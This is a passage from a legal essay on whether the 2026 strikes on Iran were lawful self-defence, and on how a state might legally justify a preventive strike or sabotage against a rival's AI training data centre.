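A defender of the war could drop the fifth step and argue that an armed *attack* was still going on, roughly as Shany and Cohen had thought in June 2025. On this view, Iran's missile barrages and its part in its proxies' attacks after October 2023 formed one continuing attack on Israel. Rubinstein quoted an earlier Legal Adviser, William Taft, who wrote in 2004 that proportionality should take into account whether an attack was part of a series and how much force would deter the next one.

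This argument addresses a weakness in the rule. If every lull ended the right of self-defence, a state could fire a few hundred missiles, stop while it rebuilt its stocks, and regain the protection of Article 2(4) each time. The defender would have to suffer another barrage before it could act against the launchers. Israel could also argue that it had to strike in February because Iran had expanded its missile production after June, and a larger arsenal might later have made Iran's nuclear sites too dangerous to attack. The continuing attack would give Israel the right of self-defence, and the limited time left to act would help to show necessity. Israel could also invite the United States to join. The International Court of Justice has held that a state may plead collective self-defence only at the victim's request, and Rubinstein said that Israel had made such a request. Waltz's letter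 in March had mentioned only close cooperation.

Even so, the facts supported this argument less well in February 2026 than in June 2025. Shany and Cohen themselves thought that ceasefires with Iran, Hamas and Hezbollah had ended or sharply reduced the main fighting. The June strikes had set back Iran's nuclear programme, so the danger was less pressing. Schmitt, who had been open to the earlier Israeli case, wrote with two colleagues shortly before the war that no similar justification existed. The war's aims also went far beyond stopping missile attacks and included destroying Iran's navy.

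The United States bombed Iran in June 2025. If a state in an ongoing conflict never has to justify attacking again, Iran could also have bombed American bases in January 2026, during the talks, and called this a continuation of its own self-defence. Rubinstein would surely answer that Iran was the original aggressor. But then the legality of an attack depends on who attacked first and whether the response was necessary, which are the questions his theory was supposed to avoid.

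Lawyers who sympathised with Israel's position therefore ranked the legal argument for the February strikes below the one for the June strikes. They could do so because the armed-attack and necessity requirements depend on particular facts, such as how recently Iran had fired and how close it was to a nuclear weapon. The arguments could be equally strong only if those facts made no legal difference.

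### Britain's bases

Before the war, the United States asked Britain for the permission it needs to use British bases for its operations, and Britain refused. British media attributed the refusal to legal advice from the Attorney General, Lord Hermer. Under the UN General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression, a state that lets another use its territory for aggression commits aggression itself, so Britain had to consider its own legal position as well as America's.

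Iran responded to the attack by firing missiles and drones at airports, hotels, ports and American bases in the Gulf. On 1 March the UK Government (2026) announced that it would let the United States use British bases after all, but only against missile facilities used in strikes on regional allies. It justified this as the collective self-defence of countries that had asked for help and had not been involved in the fighting. Prime Minister Keir Starmer, in a statement published by the UK Government, said of the American and Israeli campaign, "We are not joining these strikes".

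The international lawyer Aurel Sari reconstructed Britain's reasoning in Just Security's *The United Kingdom's Use of Force Against Iran* (2026). On his account, Iran had suffered an armed attack and could lawfully strike the American forces behind it, even at bases in the Gulf. But Iran's attacks on hotels and civilian airports were neither necessary nor proportionate, because those sites did not support the American campaign. These attacks gave the Gulf states a right of self-defence, which Britain could help them exercise. Britain could therefore support American strikes on Iranian launchers while regarding the war as a whole as unlawful.

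Sari found this coherent in principle but very hard to apply. The same aircraft, commanders and intelligence served both the defensive strikes and the wider campaign. A missile depot might be a target for either purpose, and Britain might not know which strikes it was supporting.

Other lawyers doubted the collective self-defence argument. Britain told the UN on 9 March that at least three Gulf states had requested help, but the University of Birmingham's *Diego Garcia, Hormuz, and all that* (2026) argues that Britain could not extend those requests to the United States on its own. It also questions whether a Gulf state could lawfully ask for defence against Iran from a country committing aggression against Iran. Chatham House's *UK arguments for US operations from its bases blur the line* (2026) accepts a narrower ground, a limited response to an apparent Iranian drone attack on the British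 base at Akrotiri in Cyprus. The Conservative shadow attorney general, Lord Wolfson, called the government's position "still weak and still wrong", according to Rozenberg's *UK will defend its allies*.

If the reports are accurate, legal advice led Britain to refuse the United States the use of British bases at the start of the war, and later to limit what it could attack from them. A sceptic would say that Britain decided on its interests first and found the legal reasons afterwards. The distinction between offensive and defensive strikes did suit a government that wanted to please Washington without joining the war, and memories of Iraq gave it political reasons for caution. But the reported role of legal advice still counts against the claim that law has no effect at all, because it affected a state whose help the United States wanted, even though the United States had other bases and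 ships and attacked anyway.

### Legal opinion and political reactions

On 2 April, more than a hundred US-based international law experts published a letter in Just Security, *Over 100 International Law Experts Warn* (2026). They wrote that the attack had clearly violated the Charter, because Iran had not attacked either country and there was no evidence that it was about to. The signatories included Harold Koh, a former State Department Legal Adviser, and Oona Hathaway, whose 2006 review had criticised Goldsmith and Posner's scepticism. Lawyers who disagree do not sign such a letter, so it cannot show how widely its view was shared, but Shany and Cohen also described a broad consensus among international lawyers that the war was illegal.

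Governments were more forgiving. Canada and Australia supported the American attack on Iran within hours. Britain, France and Germany said in a joint statement that they had not taken part, but did not criticise the attack. Spain condemned it and Italy later rejected its legality, while France questioned its legality but blamed Iran for the escalation. China and Russia condemned the attack, and the African Union condemned both it and Iran's response. Rebecca Hamilton, in Just Security's *International Reactions to Military Strikes on Iran* (2026), noted that Britain, France, Germany, Canada and Australia had voted the same week for a General Assembly resolution supporting Ukraine against Russia.

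Some European ministers openly gave the law limited weight. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said that classifying the events under international law would have little effect. The Dutch foreign minister said that international law was not the only framework for judging them. His Belgian counterpart, Maxime Prévot, acknowledged that the way the operation was conducted did not comply with the rules, but still called the operation justified for global security. Prévot's statement is some evidence against the parity claim, because he found the legal answer clear enough, but it supports those who doubt that the answer matters.

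Shany and Cohen proposed two ways to understand this gap between lawyers and governments. One is that an action can be "illegal but legitimate", as many people said of NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia over Kosovo in 1999. The other is a revival of the nineteenth-century right of self-preservation, which put a state's survival ahead of its ordinary legal duties. They saw a trace of that right in the paragraph of the nuclear weapons opinion that left open the question of extreme self-defence.

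Shany and Cohen did not welcome either development, since any government could abuse a right of self-preservation. But they thought international lawyers shared the blame. Iran had called for Israel's destruction for decades and had supplied arms to groups around Israel, the Security Council had done little, and the law required Israel to wait until an attack was imminent or under way. They argued that if lawyers offer threatened states no workable remedy, those states will stop listening to them. They wanted a pragmatic re-evaluation of the rules and institutions.

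A group of lawyers answered them in *Aggression, Plain and Simple* (Just Security, 2026). They argued that a state that breaks a rule to improve it proposes a new rule for everyone. The United States and Israel had proposed none, and would hardly accept one that let their enemies attack whenever those enemies felt threatened. They had also not asked the Security Council for authority or turned to the General Assembly. The lawyers thought the two governments could not blame the veto, because they would have failed to get nine votes in the Council even if nobody had used it. Instead of force, the lawyers added, states could use sanctions, travel bans and agreements such as the Iran nuclear deal, which the United States had abandoned in 2018.

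The reply is convincing about what had happened by March. Rubinstein's April statement weakens it slightly, because he did offer general propositions about ongoing conflicts and about rogue regimes with nuclear ambitions. The second proposition would still favor whoever decides which regimes are rogue. On Shany and Cohen's harder point, the reply recommends reforming the Council or making more use of the Assembly, but neither would have helped Israel quickly if it really had faced destruction. That is a reason to think the law may need changing, but it does not make the war lawful under the present rules, and Shany and Cohen did not say that it did.

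### When a state offers no legal argument

Two weeks after the Maduro raid, the German researcher Rouven Diekjobst compared it with the invasion of Iraq in *The Life and Death of the Prohibition on the Use of Force* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026). He wrote that the legal case for invading Iraq was weak but was at least designed to persuade other states, many of which answered it in legal terms. In January 2026, American officials seemed to want to keep international law out of the discussion. Stephen Miller, Trump's deputy chief of staff, said that strength, force and power govern the world. Diekjobst found that the most common response from other governments was apparent indifference, and concluded that international law was losing its place in public debate.

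Alexianu was more hopeful about the ban on force. The United States had claimed no new legal right to justify the Venezuela raid, so under paragraph 207 of the *Nicaragua* judgment the raid breached the ban without changing its content. Alexianu conceded that a rule can remain law while losing influence over what states do.

The two claims are therefore mostly compatible. Diekjobst's claim about a trend is less secure because it rests on two cases, and within two months the United States was again sending the Council a letter about self-defence. The best support for his worry came later from allied governments, when Merz and the Dutch foreign minister played down the law in a case where the United States had made a legal argument, though a poor one.

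The United States' silence over Venezuela is a problem for theories in which states always use legal language. In Posner and Goldsmith's pooling model, silence marks a state as uncooperative, yet many of the United States' partners barely reacted. Posner and Goldsmith could answer that "law enforcement" was still legal language, aimed at American courts and Congress. They could also say that observers learn nothing from silence when they have already made up their minds. On 8 January Trump said, "I don't need international law". A letter about Article 51 will hardly make a government look cooperative after a statement like that, so it loses little by not sending one.

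That second answer explains January but not March, when the same president's ambassador did send a letter. Hurd's account of law as a source of power explains the difference somewhat better. On this view, a government offers legal arguments only when it needs other people's cooperation. The raid on Caracas lasted less than half an hour and did not depend on continuing help from allies, while the war on Iran went on for weeks and the United States wanted British bases and access to the Gulf. The timing fits less well, since the letter came ten days after the first strikes and Rubinstein's statement came after seven weeks. According to the Jerusalem Post (2026), the statement came shortly before a 1 May deadline under the War Powers Resolution, so it may have been intended more for Congress than for any ally.

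Giving no legal argument also affects the rule differently from giving a bad one. After Venezuela, a government that wants to seize a foreign leader can point to what the United States did but not to any legal reason it gave. Rubinstein's statement on Iran provides legal reasoning that any government with an old enemy and an unstable ceasefire can now cite.

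## The legal case for a preventive strike on an AI programme, 2023 to 2026

Rubinstein's footnote about the last chance to stop a "rogue regime" concerned nuclear weapons. Some writers on artificial intelligence reason similarly about data centres, where companies train and run AI systems on specialised chips. They fear that a state with a far more capable system could dominate every other state, or lose control of the system and endanger everyone. Either risk may make other states want to stop the project before it succeeds.

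### Who has proposed or predicted such strikes

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI theorist who fears that advanced AI will kill everyone, called in *TIME* in 2023 for a worldwide agreement to halt the training of the largest AI systems. If a country outside the agreement assembled a large cluster of AI chips, he wrote, other states should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" (quoted in Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*). Critics objected that most international agreements bind only the states that sign them, and Yudkowsky agreed.

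Two years later, in *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) predicted that states would sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance. Dan Hendrycks runs an AI safety organisation, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They expect states to begin with espionage and covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants. They say some leaders might go on to physical ("kinetic") attacks, but think these are probably unnecessary. They also advise states to prepare more ways of sabotaging AI projects by cyberattack.

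*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that this plan will leave only the threat of missiles to deter AI projects if they become very resistant to hackers and other saboteurs.

The most direct legal claim appears in a draft treaty published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The treaty's Article XII cites Article 51 of the Charter and states that self-defence "may require pre-emptive actions" against the development of superintelligence. Any party with credible evidence of a forbidden project could take "Protective Actions", including military ones, against members or non-members. Except in emergencies, it would first have to try other means, such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. It would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop, and a council would review the action. *An International Agreement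 to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which contains a later version of the treaty, argues for spelling out these terms because clear threats deter better and written limits make abuse harder.

The draft presents the right as one that states already have. Yet its parties promise not to regard a proper Protective Action as aggression, a promise they would hardly need if Article 51 clearly covered such attacks. Among the parties, the promise could work as advance consent. The African Union's founding treaty already allows the Union to intervene in a member state in cases such as genocide, but only after a decision by its assembly. The draft would let one government act on its own reading of the evidence. States that never joined have not consented, and the parties could not free one another from the ban on attacking them, because Article 103 of the Charter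 gives Charter duties priority over any other treaty.

In August 2026 Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official, discussed strikes in a report on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that he urged the United States to start preparing for China's progress in AI by running drills. A French article, *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, adds that Stokes wants plans for bombing and cyberattacks against Chinese data centres, but calls such attacks the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war. William Hartung, an arms analyst in Washington, replied that it would be reckless to strike data centres over how China might use them in future.

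No government appears to have claimed a legal right to attack another state's AI programme to stop that state from building a more capable system. Proposals for such attacks come from researchers and think tanks, whose opinions do not count as state practice or *opinio juris*. A government making this claim would have to use arguments from cases about reactors, missiles and armed groups.

Observers disagree about whether any government will want to strike a rival's AI programme. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, estimates a 25 per cent chance that sabotage or the threat of it will slow AI development by at least six months, and thinks missile strikes are much less likely than cyberattacks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) calls it hard to imagine that the United States or China would go to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something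 that looks harmless.

### State A's letter to the Security Council

Suppose a private company in State B is training a new AI system in a single large data centre. State A's intelligence services expect training to finish in six weeks. They believe the system would give B a decisive military advantage, or that the company would fail to control it. B has not threatened A. The two governments have discussed AI safety, but B has refused to stop the training. A then destroys the data centre with conventional missiles, killing a few technicians.

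A's lawyers could write a competent letter with six arguments.

1. A took no territory and left B's government in place, so it did not use force of the kind that Article 2(4) forbids.
2. Training the system was the first stage of an armed attack.
3. B is responsible for what the company did.
4. The attack was imminent, because once the system had been copied to other sites A could no longer have stopped it.
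5. Talks had failed, and nothing short of force would have worked in time.
6. The strike hit one building and was small compared with the danger.

International lawyers would recognise every one of these arguments, which is all that the availability claim requires. They are not equally strong.

### Use of force

The first argument relies on the words "territorial integrity or political independence" in Article 2(4) of the UN Charter. If those words limit the article's ban on force, a brief strike that changes neither a border nor a government might fall outside it. This reading works only if one ignores the article's next clause, which also bans force that is inconsistent with the UN's purposes.

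Britain tried a similar argument in the *Corfu Channel* case, which the International Court of Justice decided in 1949. After mines in Albanian waters killed British sailors, the Royal Navy swept the channel for evidence without Albania's consent. Britain said the sweep threatened neither Albania's territory nor its independence. The Court held that Britain had violated Albanian sovereignty and called its claimed right of intervention "the manifestation of a policy of force". Britain had fired on nobody, so State A's missiles would be harder to excuse. State A would do better to admit that it used force and rely on self-defence.

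### Armed attack

Self-defence requires an armed attack. A's best argument borrows from what the Israeli lawyer Yoram Dinstein called "interceptive" self-defence, against an attack that has begun but has not yet done harm. The usual example is a missile in flight. A would compare a training run to this, since the finished system could disable A's defences within hours and B would need no further visible preparation.

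The comparison assumes that B has already decided to attack. A missile in flight has a target, but a partly trained AI system could end up designing drugs, writing software or planning a war. *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality* (Roscini 2026) restates the *Nicaragua* test, under which an armed attack is a use of force grave in its scale and effects. Training a system has no violent effects. Under the *Nicaragua* judgment, even supplying the finished system to A's enemies as a weapon would not be an armed attack.

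A might instead argue that B's earlier hacking of A's ministries and power grid was a series of small attacks that amount to one large one. The Jerusalem Institute of Justice's *Legal Position* (2026), an Israeli paper defending the February attack on Iran, applies this "pin-prick" theory to two years of drone attacks and sabotage at sea. The theory would help A only if B's hacking had done damage comparable to an armed attack, and it would justify force against the hackers more readily than against an unrelated training run.

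The fear that the company will lose control fits self-defence even less well, because a danger that nobody intends, however serious, is hard to describe as an attack by B. If an AI system escaped and harmed A against the wishes of everyone in B, the event would resemble a cross-border industrial disaster. In the *Oil Platforms* case, the Court gave weight to the lack of evidence that anyone had laid mines with the specific intention of harming American ships.

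### The company's private status

A must also explain why it may bomb B over the conduct of a private firm. It could argue that the firm in effect works for B, citing B's subsidies, military contracts and security advice. But the *Nicaragua* judgment set a high standard for such claims. Although the United States supported the Contras, the Court did not attribute their abuses to it, because nobody had shown that it had effective control of the operations in which the abuses occurred. A government that buys software from a company usually has less influence over it than the United States had over the Contras.

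A could argue instead that B failed to regulate the company. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that states' duty to protect life already requires them to take precautions against AI that could kill on a vast scale. The Jerusalem Institute of Justice makes a related point about Iran, quoting the *Corfu Channel* judgment, which held that a state must not knowingly let its territory be used to violate the rights of others.

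That judgment helps A less than the quotation suggests. Albania had to pay compensation for failing to warn ships about the mines, but its failure did not entitle Britain even to sweep the mines without Albania's consent. If B breaks a duty to supervise its AI companies, A may protest, claim compensation or take peaceful countermeasures. The "unwilling or unable" doctrine goes further, but the United States and its allies have used it against groups that had already killed people.

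### Redefining imminence as the last chance to act

The fourth argument matters most, because A can say little about when B would attack. It therefore relies on the last-chance reading of imminence.

Let *h* be the earliest date on which B could harm A with the new system, and *c* the last date on which A could stop it. On the temporal reading of imminence, A may act only shortly before *h*. On the last-chance reading, A may act shortly before *c*. The two dates nearly coincide when a bomber is waiting on a runway, but with AI they could be far apart. In the hypothetical, *c* is about six weeks away, because once training ends the company can copy the system to other sites. But B might need another year to turn it into a weapon. A may therefore strike now on the last-chance reading but must wait on the temporal one.

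The Jerusalem Institute of Justice argues that Iran could have produced the material for a bomb almost at once, and that a threat becomes imminent "when the technical window to prevent a catastrophe is about to close". The same argument could be made about an AI programme by changing only the nouns.

The institute cites Roscini's article for this proposition, but on the page after the one it cites, Roscini writes that a preventive response to a merely possible attack has no basis in Article 51 or in the general practice and legal beliefs of states. On Roscini's account, if anticipatory self-defence is lawful at all, the attack must be unavoidable and so close that the defender has no time for alternatives.

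Michael Schmitt's "last window of opportunity" test is better authority for a preventive strike. He argued more than twenty years ago that a state may strike in the last possible window if an attack is almost certain to come and the enemy has irrevocably committed itself to it. Kevin Jon Heller, a critic of the test, describes its later history in *The "Last Window of Opportunity" Test Is Not the Law* (Opinio Juris, 2025). In 2022 Schmitt used the test to reject Russia's case for invading Ukraine, and listed three elements: the enemy can attack, it has decided to attack, and the defender must act now or lose its chance. In 2025 he applied it to Israel's strikes on Iran, which did not yet have a nuclear weapon. He then thought it reasonable, given the danger of such weapons, to accept the likelihood that Iran would soon acquire the capability.

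State A would want the 2025 version. Heller asks how soon and how likely the acquisition must be, and whether a state with weak bombs may strike earlier than one that can destroy deep bunkers. Anything B does to protect its data centre from attack, such as burying it or spreading the work over several sites, makes *c* earlier and would therefore bring forward A's right to attack.

Under the looser version, A must still prove the other elements. A might break the danger into four steps: the training succeeds, the system gives B a decisive advantage, B's government gains control of it, and B uses it to attack A. If each step has an 80 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of an attack is 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent. For that chance to reach 95 per cent, each step would need a probability of nearly 99 per cent. A's case would fail Schmitt's original requirement that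 an attack be almost certain, unless A had extraordinary evidence, such as an order from B's leaders to attack as soon as the system was ready.

Few governments have endorsed the last-chance test. Heller counts at most four: the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and probably Israel. By contrast, ministers of the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of 120 states, declared in 2019 that Article 51 "is restrictive and should not be re-written or re-interpreted". The lawyer Nicholas Tsagourias answers that the views of the few states that have defined imminence still count when others have not offered definitions. Heller somewhat overstates the opposition when he says that 120 states have explicitly rejected the last-chance test, since the passages he quotes never mention it. But the states do condemn the doctrine of pre-emptive attack in those passages, so their position cannot fairly be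 described as silent acceptance.

A's lawyers could also cite the International Court of Justice's 1997 *Gabčíkovo–Nagymaros* judgment, about a dam project on the Danube shared by Hungary and Czechoslovakia. Hungary suspended work in 1989 because it feared for its water supply and environment. The Court said that a distant peril might count as "imminent" if it was certain and inevitable. Hungary still lost, partly because the dangers it feared were too uncertain and it had other ways to deal with them. It had also pleaded necessity, which differs from self-defence. Necessity can excuse a state for breaking an ordinary obligation, but the International Law Commission, the UN body that codified the rules on state responsibility, ruled it out for breaches of the most basic norms, including the ban on aggression.

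### Necessity and the calendar

If A persuades its audience that the threat is imminent, it must still show that no other adequate means was available. Current facts could help A most on this point, because a short deadline leaves less time for diplomacy.

On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sharply shortened its AI timelines in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All the contributors think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slow down. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent. A could argue that inspections and treaties take years to negotiate and that it had only months.

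The forecast is about when a capability will arrive, which affects *c*, not whether B will attack. It also applies to A's own laboratories. If A is training similar systems, the obvious alternative to bombing is to offer to stop its own work if B stops too. A government that has never made that offer will struggle to argue that force was its last resort. Delaney expects a state worried enough to sabotage a rival's project to be willing to limit its own too, so an attacker that raced ahead with its own programme would cast doubt on its stated motive.

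The record of diplomacy weakens A's case, at least if the two states are the United States and China. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* that, after a summit in September 2026, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents. The channel may prove useless, but a state would have to try it before striking, or explain why it was bound to fail. When South Africa attacked in 1986, governments criticised it for doing so while mediation was still under way.

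Hendrycks and colleagues suggest other alternatives: states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, and AI systems could eventually check a rival's code on site and report only whether the project obeys agreed limits. They also expect states to use espionage and cyberattacks before missiles. If A could have spoiled the training run quietly, the missiles were not necessary.

Forecasting the need for force is harder still when the danger lies years away. Grimal and Pollard, in *Embodied Artificial Intelligence and Jus Ad Bellum Necessity*, defend pre-emptive action against threats that are not imminent, but admit that the longer the interval, the closer it comes to being impossible to prove that force is a last resort. They propose letting an advanced AI system calculate whether force will be the only option at the later date. In their example, the system applies this test in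 2021 to a threat expected in 2029. Roscini doubts that anyone could turn context-dependent concepts such as necessity and proportionality into computer code. Even if the forecast were accurate, State B and the Security Council would have to trust a calculation made by the attacker's own system.

A could take a final argument from the Jerusalem Institute of Justice, which invokes the maxim that the law does not compel the impossible. The institute says further talks were pointless once Iran could build a bomb almost immediately. But a state can rely on the maxim only if it has shown that talks could not work, and the Omani mediators were still planning more.

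The institute also cites Israel's bombing of a suspected Syrian reactor in 2007. The International Atomic Energy Agency concluded in 2011 that the building had very likely been a reactor that Syria should have declared. The institute treats this finding as legal approval after the event, but the agency did not judge whether the bombing was lawful. State A could not obtain even a finding like this after a strike, because no treaty bans B from training a powerful AI system and no agency inspects data centres for such work.

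### Proportionality

A's strike looks modest because it destroyed one building at night. Few people would have been nearby if B had followed the advice of Hendrycks and colleagues to put large data centres far from cities. A would compare a few deaths with the loss of its independence or the extinction of humanity.

Lawyers who measure a response against the attack that prompted it would have nothing to weigh against a strike on B, because B has harmed nobody. Even where there was real damage, the Court in *Oil Platforms* thought that destroying Iranian platforms and ships in April 1988 was disproportionate to the mining of one American warship, which had not sunk and had lost none of its crew.

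Others measure a response against the effort needed to remove the danger. This standard suits A better, but one strike might delay the system only by months, because B can rebuild, rent chips elsewhere, and give its leading company all the other companies' computers. To stop the system for good, A might have to bomb dozens of sites, including chip factories, and keep bombing new ones. That would be a major war, possibly with a nuclear power. A small strike is easier to call proportionate but harder to call necessary, since it may not achieve its purpose.

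The harm would also spread beyond B. Hospitals, banks and companies in many countries may depend on the same data centres. Under Dill's proposed test, which counts harm to third countries, the risk of nuclear war could outweigh everything A hoped to gain.

### The plea of survival

Some of A's supporters would appeal to survival instead of arguing about these details. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a state's survival is threatened if a rival either loses control of its AI or keeps control of a powerful one. A could conclude that a rule requiring it to wait would force it to accept its own destruction.

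The Jerusalem Institute of Justice makes this plea for Israel, citing the 1996 nuclear weapons opinion. It says the judges declined to hold the use of force illegal when a state's survival is at stake. But the passage it relies on concerned a state already entitled to defend itself, and State A would cite that passage to avoid having to show an armed attack.

The plea also depends on the prediction that winning the race to AGI would make a state dominant, which well-informed people reject. Stokes's report, published by the Washington think tank CNAS (2026), says that dominance would not be automatic, because the state would still have to turn the technology into wealth and power at an acceptable cost, and might fail. In Lawfare, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue that the outcome depends on nuclear deterrence. In their view, the winner will not rule the world if nuclear weapons remain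 effective, and if AGI threatens to make those weapons useless, states will take great risks to preserve them, whoever is ahead.

A nuclear-armed State A would therefore have to show that B's system could find or disable almost its entire arsenal. Delaney gives reasons to doubt that even an early superintelligence could do this. Governments can isolate their launch systems from outside networks, and dozens of warheads might survive an attempt to disable the rest. A state without nuclear weapons could argue more convincingly that its survival was at stake, but it would also have more to fear from B's response.

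Even a sincere plea of survival does not settle which state should give way. B can say that it needs the system because A is building one, and that A's missiles threatened B's existence. If survival overrides the armed-attack requirement for A, it also does so for B, and neither state then has the stronger legal case. The parity claim would then be true of AI strikes, but only because lawyers had dropped the requirement that now distinguishes the two cases.

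Douglas Feith, a Pentagon official in the George W. Bush administration, accepts more openly that preventive war conflicts with the existing standard. In *“Imminence” Is the Wrong Standard for Iran*, he contends that insisting on imminence would make international law irrelevant. That is a reason to change the rule, and by giving it he concedes that imminence is an obstacle to force under the law as commonly understood.

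### Iran's attacks on data centres in the Gulf

A's lawyers would find a precedent involving data centres. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and soon afterwards a drone that landed nearby damaged a third, in Bahrain. Banking and delivery services in the Emirates failed. The Intercept describes the strikes as the first deliberate attacks on private data centres in military history. Moffet and Travers report in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* that American and Israeli forces bombed at least two data centres in Tehran on 5 March.

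Iran's attacks on the Amazon data centres took place during a war. In Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt examine them only under *jus in bello*, the law on conduct during war, and leave aside whether Iran had any right to use force against the Emirates or Bahrain. *Jus in bello* does not determine when a state at peace may begin a war. Under its rules, a data centre is a lawful target if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. If there is doubt, the attacker must treat it as civilian.

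Iran's stated reason also differed from State A's. Iranian state television cited the centres' role in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence activities, which is a claim about present use. Iran did not say that Amazon was about to build a decisive AI system. Its claim may also have been false. Klonowska and Schmitt found no public evidence that any army was using those centres, and Moffet and Travers think the attacks were probably war crimes. The episode proves that drones can disable a data centre, but it adds nothing to the state practice that would support a right of preventive self-defence.

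The same rules would make A's target doubtful even if A had a right to use force. Ioannis Kalpouzos, an international lawyer, told The Intercept that a data centre could become a target if it was currently helping to train a model that an army was using in its operations. Past training is not enough, according to Just Security. Planned military use can also make a data centre a target, but A would need evidence that B's army intended to use it. A company training a general-purpose system for sale would normally be protected as a civilian business.

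The Gulf attacks could still tempt A to change its argument. If A claimed, as Rubinstein did over Iran, that an old armed conflict with B had never ended, it could present the data centre as another target in that conflict and avoid arguing about imminence. It would then face Finucane's objections to Rubinstein, and the further problem that the company had no part in the earlier fighting.

### Sabotage below the threshold of force

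A's best legal option may be to avoid using missiles. Corn and Jensen (2023), in *“Attacking” Big Data*, considered how the United States might slow China's development of AI by interfering with the data it uses. Their main example is data poisoning, in which an attacker secretly corrupts a system's training data so that the finished system works badly. If data poisoning does not amount to force, it does not breach Article 2(4), and the attacker need not plead self-defence.

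The two lawyers do not recommend such operations. In a summary of the chapter, the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, they judge data poisoning unlikely to count as force and find it "extremely unlikely" that China's AI development could be an imminent armed attack on the United States. Their legal argument therefore does not use the claim of imminent armed attack on which State A's missile strike depends.

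Applied to the steps that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, their analysis gives roughly the following results.

| Step | Example | Probable legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading the messages of a company's engineers | No general ban in international law |
| Covert sabotage | Corrupting training data, or making chips fail more often | Usually below the threshold of force, but possibly unlawful intervention |
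| Open cyberattack | Shutting down cooling systems or a power plant | Force if the physical damage or injury is serious enough |
| Kinetic attack | Destroying the data centre with missiles | Force, and probably an armed attack that lets B defend itself |

The borders between these steps are uncertain. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, physically damaged Iranian centrifuges used to enrich uranium. Many lawyers consider it a use of force, but as Corn and Jensen note, no state has called it one. An operation meant only to slow a training run could go wrong and start a fire.

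Even if A doesn't use force, it must respect the rule against intervention. An act breaks that rule if it coerces another state on a matter that state is free to decide, such as its economic or technological policy. Corn and Jensen give more weight to the intended result than to the method. Corrupting some data to slow China's progress might not be coercive, but using sabotage to dictate China's choices, or to take away a choice that belongs to it, might be.

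This distinction is a problem for State A, because it wants to prevent the system from existing. Minor interference is easier to defend but may achieve little. Sabotage that could end the project takes a major decision away from B and looks much more like unlawful intervention. A could call it a countermeasure, but a countermeasure must respond to an earlier wrong, and Corn and Jensen think that in most cases AI research does not wrong anyone.

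A plea of necessity might serve A better here than it did for missiles, because breaking the rule against intervention is less serious than aggression. A would have to show that it faced a grave and imminent peril and had no other way to avert it. It could cite the Court's remark about distant but inevitable dangers, but it would then have to prove that the danger from B's system was inevitable. Hungary could not prove this about the danger to the Danube.

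Secret sabotage leaves other governments little to judge. After a missile strike on state B, state A would have to explain to the Security Council why it attacked. If A instead corrupts one of B's training runs, it sends the Council no explanation, and B may never learn why its system performed badly.

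## What could still limit the case for such a strike

State A can hardly hide a missile strike, so it will have to defend one in public. Even if no court ever hears the case after A sends the Security Council the letter with six arguments, B can use A's arguments against A, other governments can reject them, allies can withhold help, and voters can object.

### A rule that also covers A's own data centres

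A state that defends a strike on legal grounds has to rely on a general rule, such as "a state may destroy a foreign data centre if the finished system would give its owner a decisive advantage and this is the last chance to stop it." Any other state that meets those conditions can then use the same rule, including the target of the strike.

Suppose A and B have similar programmes and A is slightly ahead. A's training finishes in four weeks and B's in six, and each can copy its system to other sites as soon as training ends. Under A's own last-chance rule, B may therefore bomb A two weeks before A may bomb B. If the two programmes are equally exposed, the rule favours the state that is behind, because the leader's system gets out of reach first. A government that thinks it is ahead has a selfish reason not to propose such a rule.

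A could narrow the rule to systems built by aggressive governments or careless companies. B would then describe A's government and companies in those terms, so the narrower wording helps only if outsiders can check whether it applies. They could do so if the rule covered only data centres that refuse international inspection. But A would have to open its own data centres to inspection before it could credibly rely on that rule, and if B opened its data centres too, A would lose its ground for the strike.

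The price of A's argument is easy to overstate. B doesn't need A's rule in order to hit back, because A's missiles would probably be an armed attack and give B an ordinary right of self-defence. The argument adds only the risk that some state will attack A's data centres that would otherwise have left them alone. Let *r* be that added probability, *L* the loss to A if it happens, and *G* what A gains by having the argument. A should make the argument only if

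*G* > *rL*.

With *L* at 100 and *G* at 3, A should drop the argument once *r* passes 3 per cent. A might still launch the strike and justify it on other grounds, such as an old armed conflict with B that never ended. The argument's generality therefore discourages A from using it, but limits the strike only if A has no better argument.

Two past cases fit this modest view. American lawyers left self-defence out of the case for the Cuban quarantine partly because of how other states might use the argument, but the quarantine went ahead. In 1981 Israel had nuclear facilities of its own and still claimed a right to bomb Iraq's reactor, perhaps because it doubted that Iraq could bomb them.

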